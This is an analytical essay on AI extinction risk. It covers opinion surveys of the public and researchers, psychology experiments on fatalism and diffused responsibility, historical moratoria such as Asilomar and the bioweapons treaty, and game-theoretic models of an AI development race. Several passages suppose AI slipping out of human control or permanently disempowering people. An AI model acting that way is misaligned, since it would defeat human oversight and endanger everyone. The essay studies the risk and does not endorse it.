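Americans are more worried than researchers about where AI is going, and fewer of them want it to go faster. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. These answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because "somewhat likely" might mean 20 percent to one person and 60 percent to another.

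*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of Americans in the Sentience Institute's nationally representative 2023 survey thought AI development was too fast, and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. About 30 percent thought the pace was fine, and 19 percent were unsure. In contrast, a third of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said faster progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

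Part of the gap comes from different expectations about who will benefit. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. In a long-running panel organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, members of the public expected less progress than experts on 71 percent of the questions, so expectations of faster progress do not seem to explain the public's greater worry.

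Neither these answers nor the answers to the Sentience Institute's question show whether people think advanced AI is inevitable. A person can be pessimistic about AI without being a fatalist, and can think development is too fast while also thinking that complaining about it is useless.

These surveys also don't show what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for large benefits. To measure that, a pollster would need to name the benefit, such as a cure for most diseases, and ask for the highest risk of extinction the respondent would accept to get it. The pollster would also have to say whether the alternative is getting the cure later or never, because the calculated risk cutoff depends heavily on that. Even if a majority accepted some risk, whether they may impose it on everyone else would be a separate question.

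### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

The risk people would accept also depends on how bad they think extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people, including members of the British and American public and British students, to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The key question was whether the difference is greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or between 80 percent dead and everyone dead.

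Anyone who chooses the second difference thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because that difference involves far fewer deaths but rules out any recovery. Only about a quarter of participants in the basic version of the experiment chose it. Participants did think humanity should prevent extinction, but most thought the first billions of deaths mattered more than the further loss from extinction.

The answers changed a lot with small changes to the question. When Schubert and colleagues reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences, and explained that survivors could recover and have a long future, about half judged extinction uniquely bad. The share was a little under half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and when the victims were zebras. It was about three quarters when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise go on to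 a future better than today's in every way. They concluded that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering and don't think much about the lost future.

The unprompted judgement is fairly close to the approach of Bostrom's calculation, which counts only people now alive. But about a third of the people who held this view dropped it after a short reminder, so it is weak support for any policy. The last result also complicates the promise of abundance from AI. A wonderful future is a reason to build AI, but if humanity could reach the same future later and more safely, it is equally a reason not to hurry. None of these experiments asked about AI or about how much risk participants would take, so they show only how people value outcomes.

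### Who answers, and what they are asked

The most common objection to AI Impacts' numbers is that few people reply. A reader responding to Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, noted that only 15 percent of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, and suggested that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened it. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that can be looked up for people who never reply, but it can't rule out a difference in their opinions about extinction. The response rate fell to 10 percent in the next survey.

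Who chooses to take part can greatly affect a survey's results. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the 2023 extinction question, the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, along with changes to the wording and more than two years of progress in AI. The people who answer an emailed survey from AI Impacts are surely less unusual than that audience, but no one knows by how much.

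Wording also affects the answers. In 2023, the median estimate was 5 percent when Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10 percent when they asked about this happening because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different respondents answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the estimates clearly depend on what the question brings to mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey as more robust than its critics assume and compares four wordings of the question. All four produced estimates well above zero, and that finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

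News reports simplify survey results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites January 2024 headlines that said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey question also covered a permanent loss of power that people might survive.

Respondents also seem not to think their forecasts through. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers are unsure of the reason. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi found similar problems in the 2023 answers. He thought it made no sense that respondents gave a low chance of machines being vastly better than humans two years after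 surpassing them at everything. Respondents this inconsistent about jobs are probably not much more careful when they estimate the risk of extinction.

### Whether the stated number guides what people do

In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also cited by Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with a median of 10 percent, because a person can consider a risk substantial when asked about it but worry more about deepfakes. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

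The public behaves in much the same way. SmarterArticles describes someone who reads that AI may kill everyone and opens a chatbot within the hour, and notes that 85 percent of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found the tools at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot is only weak evidence that people don't believe what they told the pollster, because giving it up would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Votes, donations and career choices would be better evidence, since someone who took the danger seriously might expect at least some of these to matter. The survey contains no such evidence about a researcher who answers "10 percent" and "faster". That person may have weighed the benefits of AI against the danger, or may have given a round number without much thought.

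## Psychological experiments on inevitability and responsibility

An engineer who calls AI dangerous but unstoppable may have weighed the evidence carefully, or believing AI unstoppable may have made the danger easier to accept. Interviews can't show which happened, since the engineer may not know. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by telling randomly chosen people that an event is likely, or that others can cause it anyway, and observing what changes. The best-known experiments of this kind concern elections, speed limits and laboratory mice. None of those described here mentioned AI, so applying their results to the people who build it requires further argument.

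### Liking what seems likely

People tend to expect the outcomes they prefer. In the 1980 American presidential election, the correlation between expecting a candidate to win and preferring him was about 0.5. This could be wishful thinking, or people could be talking themselves into liking what they expect, which psychologists call rationalisation. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) separated these explanations by controlling what people expected.

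In the week before the November 2000 election, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey opened with a forecast credited to a group of experts with an excellent record. The five versions ranged from Al Gore winning by 51 percent to 43 to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated each man higher when his victory seemed more likely. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell, but the evidence that they rated Bush higher as his chances rose was weaker (p = 0.07, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out chance). The test statistic printed beside that result doesn't fit the p value, so one of the two is probably a misprint. People without a party showed no effect.

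People who read a forecast that Gore will win also learn that other voters like him, which might itself persuade them. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by asking 203 Stanford students about tuition fees, which the university's trustees control. Students read that there was a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a very large or very small rise or cut. The more likely a large change was, the more desirable they found it, even when it was a rise. The likelihood of a small change made no difference. Kay and colleagues think this may be why an earlier study by McGuire and McGuire found no rationalisation, since its events, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches, may not have mattered enough to the participants.

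AI matters a lot to the people who build it, so they should be prone to the same effect. Musk's statements fit the pattern, since he first decided that nobody could stop AI and later doubted that anyone should. But the students in the experiment always rated fee cuts above fee rises, however likely the rise. Rationalisation made a bad prospect look somewhat better, but not good. It could plausibly make a worried engineer less worried, but there is much less reason to think it could reconcile someone to extinction.

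Kay and colleagues based their experiments partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. Vaidis and co-authors (2024) tried to replicate one of the main experimental designs in dissonance research, using a plan that experts had vetted in advance, and failed. Sleegers (2024), replying to critics for the team in *When replication fails*, agreed that testing one design cannot disprove the theory. The failure is at most indirect evidence against Kay and colleagues' results, because dissonance research has mostly concerned people's own choices and their participants had not chosen anything.

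People's attitudes to an event may depend more on whether it is certain than on how likely it is. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and others read that it would introduce them if most officials voted in favour, which they probably would. Compared with students who read neither statement, those told the limits were certain liked them more (p = 0.04), and those told they were likely liked them less (p = 0.06). Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

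These are weak results from a small sample, but a second experiment with 258 Americans, about a ban on using a phone while driving, showed the same pattern more clearly. Participants said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain, and more when officials had even a small chance of rejecting it. Neither shift occurred when the ban applied only to India.

Laurin and colleagues meant this to reconcile research in which people accept what they can't change with research in which they resist it. It does so only partly, because every forecast in the election and tuition experiments was uncertain, and people still viewed an outcome more favorably when it was likelier. Perhaps the difference is that a speed limit takes away a freedom more directly than a new president or a higher fee does.

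If the pattern did hold for AI, people convinced that superintelligence is certain would make peace with it, while those who saw a slim chance of preventing it would resist. However, few people think of superintelligence as a rule that stops them doing something. A global ban would be such a rule for developers, and the experiments suggest that they would resent it most while they still had some chance of defeating it. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise every certainty, such as a government's announcement that it would arrange all marriages. A follow-up paper, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people viewed restrictive policies favourably when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. Many people may accept AI in the same way, without much thought.

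Laurin later tested whether attitudes shift again once a change takes effect, in three field studies reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. After Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios came into force, smokers said they had smoked less in those places before the ban than they had originally reported.

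In the third study, Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his first inauguration than they had before it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the shift occurred even among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony or had preferred another candidate. This was the only study Laurin preregistered, committing to her analysis in advance. Such a shift doesn't always happen. After the 2020 election, many of Trump's supporters called the count fraudulent instead of warming to Joe Biden.

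Superintelligence has not arrived, so nobody could yet have rationalised it in this way. Laurin's finding is more immediately useful for judging restrictions on AI. She concludes that polls taken before a policy begins will overestimate opposition to it afterwards. A pause on large training runs might therefore become more acceptable once it had started, as the bottle ban did.

### Harm that would happen anyway

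People who rationalise change their minds about what is desirable, but people can also keep thinking something is wrong and do it anyway because refusing seems pointless. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Each participant could receive 10 euros and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or receive nothing and let it live for about two more years. Before choosing, they watched a video of mice being killed this way.

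Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and did not know what the rest of their group had chosen. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took it (p = 0.04). Every group contained at least one such person, so every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved many of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

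A little arithmetic shows why someone who cares about mice might still take the money. Let *c* be how much a participant minds the death of the mice, measured against the value they place on 10 euros. Let *p* be the chance that they are pivotal, meaning that everyone else in the group refuses and their own choice decides whether the mice live. Then:

- taking the money is worth 1 − *c*
- refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice die anyway unless the participant is pivotal

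Taking the money is at least as good as refusing it whenever *c* is no greater than 1/*p*. For someone deciding alone, *p* is 1, so they take the money only if they mind the death no more than they value 10 euros. Someone in a group who puts *p* at 10 percent takes it even if they mind the deaths ten times as much as they value 10 euros.

Participants behaved broadly as this predicts, and those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often. Half of the participants put their chance of being pivotal above 10 percent. The actual chance was only about 0.2 percent, because about 41 percent of people refused and a participant was pivotal only if all seven others refused. Most participants therefore greatly overestimated their influence, and more accurate beliefs would have given them even more reason to take the money. Some people don't reason this way at all, since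 17.9 percent of those who were sure they were not pivotal still refused.

The result also shows how badly individually sensible choices can turn out. Falk and colleagues estimate, using a model with some strong assumptions, that participants on average minded the deaths of eight mice as much as losing 71 euros. All the mice died so that some members of each group could have 10 euros each. If everyone had refused, the average participant would have been much better off by their own standards. Pichai described the same structure when he called an AI pause a collective action problem.

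Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation (p = 0.004). When participants chose again, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. The replication is encouraging, although it came from the same team.

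In another version of the charity experiment, the eight group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of those who followed kept the money. Those who went first initially behaved much like people deciding alone, with 43.3 percent keeping the money. But only two of the 30 groups saved their donation, and in the second round 76.7 percent of those who went first kept the money. This resembles Musk's path from asking others to slow down to founding an AI company. It also suggests that a leading laboratory, which others watch, has less excuse than one that joins a race already under way.

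Falk and colleagues also tested whether participants had convinced themselves that others would be selfish in order to excuse their own choice. They asked 87 people with nothing at stake to predict how the groups would behave. The participants' average estimate of the chance of being pivotal was slightly higher than these observers' estimate, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the idea that people who say "someone else would do it" are always deceiving themselves, though the participants were tempted with only 10 euros, which is little compared with a stake in an AI company.

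Falk and colleagues also give real examples. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia because other Western countries would take over the business with fewer scruples. Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, said that if he had refused to take part in the company's deceptions, it would have found another finance chief. He added that this did not excuse him, any more than it would excuse a murderer. Anthropic's case for being at the frontier has the same form as Johnson's argument.

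The excuse is stronger in the mouse experiment than in the AI industry. One person taking the money was enough to kill all the mice, so a second person who took it did no additional harm, whereas a second AI company may do additional harm by making the first one hurry. The participants also had no way to reach an agreement, while companies and governments can negotiate and inspect each other. On the other hand, a developer who thinks that AI will cure diseases, or that their own work makes it safer, has a reason to continue that the participants in Bonn lacked, because they could not claim that gassing mice would help anyone else.

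### Curiosity about a harmful outcome

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, found that people will sometimes expose themselves to something unpleasant just to find out what happens. They told 54 students waiting for an experiment that they could pass the time by clicking some pens. Half had ten pens with coloured stickers showing which five would give an electric shock. The others had ten identical pens and knew only that some gave shocks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students with the identical pens clicked about five, while those who knew what each pen would do clicked about three, two of which gave shocks.

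The groups differed less in shocks than in clicks. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that students in the uncertain group received more shocks. Half of the pens were electrified, so five clicks would give two or three shocks on average, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were electrified. In another experiment, students clicked buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the sounds were unknown and about 28 when most were labelled, and those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

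According to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee has asked whether scientists develop new weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". An experiment with pens cannot answer that question, because the students risked only a brief shock to themselves, not the lives of people who had never agreed to take part. Musk's wish to be alive to see an AI apocalypse expresses curiosity about a terrible outcome, but it does not show that he would cause one in order to watch it.

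A more specific reason for doubt comes from a further experiment, in which participants could click on blurred pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. They clicked less and were happier when the researchers first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice. Leading AI researchers have had years to consider the possible consequences of their work, and many have publicly estimated how likely those consequences are. If curiosity still drives them, it does so despite the kind of reflection that weakened it in the experiment. The effect seems more likely to influence small decisions that nobody stops to think about, such as whether to run one more test of a new model's abilities.

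### The missing mood

In *Musk's non-missing mood*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who worked at Open Philanthropy, describes machine-learning researchers who told him that AI might destroy civilisation within a few decades. Some put the chance at 5 percent and others as high as 40, yet many did not seem upset and were not doing anything about it. He calls this a "missing mood", the economist Bryan Caplan's term for the absence of a feeling that people would predictably show if they really believed what they said.

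Muehlhauser gave Musk as an example of someone who did have the mood. In the 2018 interview with Joe Rogan, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and looked dejected before saying that nobody had listened. Muehlhauser also cited Musk's founding of Neuralink to help avert an AI catastrophe. Musk's distress in 2018 may have been sincere, but he later joined the race by starting xAI and told people to enjoy the ride.

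This observation comes from an unspecified number of conversations, not an experiment, and it has several possible explanations. The researchers may have been repeating a number they didn't believe, as Muehlhauser suspects. They may also have believed it and got used to it, in the way that people with a serious illness often return to their normal mood. One commenter on the post suggested that people start to care about the fate of humanity only when they think they can affect it. If so, the missing mood is related to the Bonn result, where people who thought their choice made no difference found it easier to take the money. A calm researcher might then sincerely believe in the danger while being fatalistic about the outcome.

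Feelings are a poor test of belief. Surgeons operate calmly on patients they know may die. Muehlhauser's other criterion, whether people take any action, is more useful, because a researcher who expects a 40 percent chance of disaster has reason to change jobs, donate money or press for regulation whatever their mood.

### How to test these mechanisms on AI

An experiment on AI could randomly assign people to read that superintelligence is certain, that it is likely but preventable, or nothing about its likelihood. The researchers would then ask participants whether they want superintelligence and, separately, whether they will do something to oppose it, such as writing to a legislator.

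If the tuition result carries over, people will want superintelligence more as it comes to seem likelier. The speed-limit result predicts that they will want it more only if they think it is certain, and that people who think it can be prevented will want it less than those who read nothing about it. The mouse result predicts that people will act less when they think they can't change anything, even if they want superintelligence no more than before.

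Such an experiment would still have to recruit people who work in AI, or at least people with a lot to gain from it. In the election study, people without a party showed no rationalisation, so a sample of the general public, many of whom rarely think about superintelligence, could miss an effect that is strong among developers.

### Explaining a belief does not refute it

In the charity experiment, many people who couldn't see the others' choices kept the money, probably because they expected somebody else in their group to keep it. Their belief was convenient and is easy to explain psychologically, but it was also true, because at least two people in each of those groups kept the money. Whether a rival would build superintelligence if OpenAI stopped likewise depends on the rival and on what governments do, and nobody can find out by studying the motives of OpenAI's staff.

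A psychological explanation for someone's opinion can still be a reason to give it less weight. If engineers would come to believe that AI is inevitable whether or not it is, their belief is very weak evidence of inevitability. An outsider then has to look at the evidence directly, and may find that the engineers were right.

Opponents of AI development are equally subject to these mechanisms. People who think others will probably, but not certainly, force AI on them may exaggerate the value of what they could lose, as drivers did with their phones. People who expect a ban may start to play down the benefits it would rule out. Curiosity can also help spread warnings of extinction, because people find it hard not to click on an unanswered question about whether everyone will die.

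The mouse experiment also applies to opponents. A person who signs a petition for a permanent ban almost certainly won't decide whether one happens, so they can enjoy taking a stand without thinking much about the patients AI might have cured. Opponents may also have a missing mood. If they believe superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and still want to delay it by fifty years, one would expect them to be troubled by the people who will die in the meantime. They may be right about the delay even if they are not troubled.

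## Whether AI development can be stopped

Fatalism about AI development often rests on the historical claim that nobody can hold back a technology once it is useful enough. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that people do this all the time. She lists technologies that have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year.

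She also doubts that economic demand is as powerful as fatalists assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. People can evidently neglect something valuable for a long time. But nobody is neglecting AI, so a better precedent would be a technology that some people were determined to have and others tried to stop.

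### Recombinant DNA, cloning and biological weapons

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. These scientists wanted the technology themselves. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976, which it could enforce because it funded much of the research. It relaxed them within a few years when the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

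Asilomar briefly delayed a valuable technology and was never meant to stop it. The moratorium held partly because the field was small and its members expected to resume work soon. The first companies built on the technique appeared only after the moratorium ended, so nobody had to justify the delay to investors.

Restraint has lasted much longer with human reproductive cloning. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why. But few people wanted human cloning. Its advocates included some fertility doctors and a religious sect that claimed a success in 2002 without proof. The procedure was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only success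 in 277 attempts. Fatalists can fairly say that human cloning was not useful enough to test their claim.

More people have a reason to want heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Parents could use it to avoid passing on a disease. Grace adds that it could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, even though they have no explicit agreement not to. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court in China later sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against heritable editing failed to prevent this first case but has so far kept it from becoming a regular practice. Some American companies have since raised money for research on embryo editing, so the norm may only have delayed it. A ban on superintelligence would have to work better than this norm,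 because if the fears about superintelligence are correct, a single violation could kill everyone.

Both Cold War superpowers had biological weapons programmes. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972, but it included no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted its existence in 1992.

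The United States stopped developing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union carried on for about two decades and used recombinant DNA to try to make deadlier microbes. This is the best historical evidence for the view that a ban on AI would restrain only those who obey it. However, the Soviet cheating did not lead to disaster for the United States. It still had nuclear weapons, so a secret Soviet stock of anthrax did not leave it defenceless.

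### Why AI may be harder to restrain

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two writers who argue that being cheated on an AI treaty would be much worse than being cheated on a nuclear one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign a treaty would also realise that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do so. Hunter Ash, who is not worried about AI safety, adds that a country can deter an attack by building nuclear weapons without using them. If building superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that abstained would have nothing to retaliate with.

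None of the historical cases combined such a large prize with so little chance to respond to cheating. But the prize exists only if the winner's AI does what the winner wants. Grace points out that if superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, nobody has much reason to build it. She compares not building it to not eating sand, which requires no treaty. Her comparison works for people who are already convinced of the danger, but a ban would have to stop people who think the risk is 1 percent and still see an enormous prize.

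AI may be easier to restrain than biological weapons in that its development is easier to detect. The Soviet Union could hide biological weapons work in what looked like pharmaceutical factories. Training the most advanced AI models currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to conceal. This advantage could shrink, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

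### How a race erodes caution

Several economists and philosophers have used formal models to ask whether competitors would stop even if they wanted to. The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

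Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster in the 1 in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

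With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams that mind losing half as much, it is zero. Enmity therefore has a large effect on the risk. This makes Coxon's complaint about "excessive paranoia" of OpenAI and China inside Anthropic more serious, because a company that exaggerates how bad a rival's victory would be will take more risks to prevent it.

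Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent if the teams learn their own abilities, and is the same if they also learn each other's. But the model assumes that a team that isn't in a hurry can always make its AI perfectly safe, and that no team can decline to race. It can therefore explain why a race makes AI more dangerous, but not whether the teams could have avoided one.

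*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a situation closer to that of executives who fear what they are building. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

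This result also complicates proposals to limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can leave firms with more to spend on safety, so a cap could do harm. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may ask for industry-wide rules because such rules would relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety. If so, executives who call for regulation while investing billions in AI may be sincere.

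### A race with two stable outcomes

A small example with invented numbers shows how firms can end up in a race that they would all prefer to avoid. Two firms each decide whether to build superintelligence. If either or both build it, there is a 20 percent chance of doom, which costs each firm 100. If doom does not happen, the builder wins a prize of 10, or an average of 5 if both build and have equal chances of winning. A firm's expected payoffs are:

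| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm builds** | −16 | −12 |
| **Firm abstains** | −20 | 0 |

If both firms build, each has an expected payoff of −16, from an 80 percent chance of a prize worth 5 on average and a 20 percent chance of losing 100. A firm that expects its rival to build does better by building (−16) than by abstaining (−20), while one that expects its rival to abstain does better by abstaining (0) than by building (−12). It is stable for both firms to build or for both to abstain, because neither would gain by changing its decision alone.

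With these numbers, the firm should build only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to build. If both firms put the chance at 70 percent, neither builds. If a confident speech about AI's inevitability persuades them that it is 80 percent, both build. The belief that nobody can stop AI can therefore cause the race that the firms expect. Grace described a game of this kind in 2022 and called it the "safety-or-suicide race".

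*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a race like the one in the example a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. In the example, the firms face a stag hunt if the chance of doom is above about 9 percent and a prisoner's dilemma if it is between about 5 and 9 percent. Below 5 percent, both would prefer racing to mutual restraint.

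Ash claims that deterrence fails unless p(doom) is well above 50 percent. That would be right if doom were only as bad as victory is good, but in the example doom is ten times as bad, so the threshold is much lower. The threshold could be higher for an executive who hopes that superintelligence will save him from dying of old age, because he may value victory far more than the example assumes.

Ash's other worry, about how bad it would be to lose, makes an agreement more fragile but doesn't affect the threshold. The more a firm fears losing, the more confident it has to be that its rival will keep the agreement. If the winner also takes 10 from a firm that abstained or lost the race, a firm should build once it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to build, rather than 75 percent.

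Changing one assumption in the two-firm example also strengthens the fatalist's case. If one firm thinks the chance of doom is only 5 percent, it will prefer to build whether or not its rival does. The worried firm knows this and builds too. A single unconcerned competitor can therefore start a race that everyone else would prefer to avoid, unless someone persuades or forces it to stop. Since experts disagree so widely about the risk, at least one such competitor probably exists.

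### What competitors would have to know

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop permanently. Going further raises profits but also adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms. When the risk is high enough relative to the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

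If firms instantly see each other stop, they never go beyond the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival had stopped for good. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may wait a long time for the other to follow. Racing forever can then be stable, and if the firms do race forever, disaster is certain eventually.

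Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that would never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, the firms race until disaster, even when both are rational. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. Faster monitoring can then worsen the outcome at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, though further increases in speed can improve it.

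This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases the danger, because the two findings involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues studied information about how capable each team is, which a team can use to judge when it needs to take risks to win, while Fudenberg and Koh studied information about whether a rival is still racing. An inspector who could confirm that a company had stopped a training run, without revealing how good its models were, would provide the second, more useful kind.

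### The replaceability argument

In the example, a firm whose rival builds does better to build too, because a second builder adds nothing to the chance of doom. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, similarly concludes that delay offers no protection if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. This is the replaceability argument in mathematical form, and a small change in the assumed risk overturns it. If a second builder raises the chance of doom from 20 percent to more than about 24 percent, perhaps by making the first one hurry, a firm does better to abstain even if it is certain that its rival will build.

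For a single engineer, the argument depends on who would take the job instead. AI companies pay leading researchers enormous salaries, which would make little sense if the next candidate were just as good. An engineer who leaves therefore probably slows the company down slightly. The argument is stronger for a junior employee doing routine work than for a famous scientist, although famous scientists most often have to defend their choice in public.

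A whole firm is harder to replace, but many of its staff and investors might move to its rivals. Its departure would increase the risk only if those rivals were less careful, and not every leading laboratory can be more careful than the others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes one's opponents more likely to race. The replaceability argument depends on rivals' behavior being fixed, but companies watch each other closely, so one company's decision to build can influence what the others do.

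Even a firm that cannot stop its rivals may do more good by concentrating on safety than by trying to win. Grace illustrates this with a simple spreadsheet model in which a rival puts everything into making AI more capable, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of one side's safety research reaches the other. The firm's best choice in this case is to put everything into safety, which gives up any chance of winning but makes the rival's victory much safer. She doesn't claim that the model is accurate, but it is a useful counterexample to the assumption that a careful firm must be in the lead to help.

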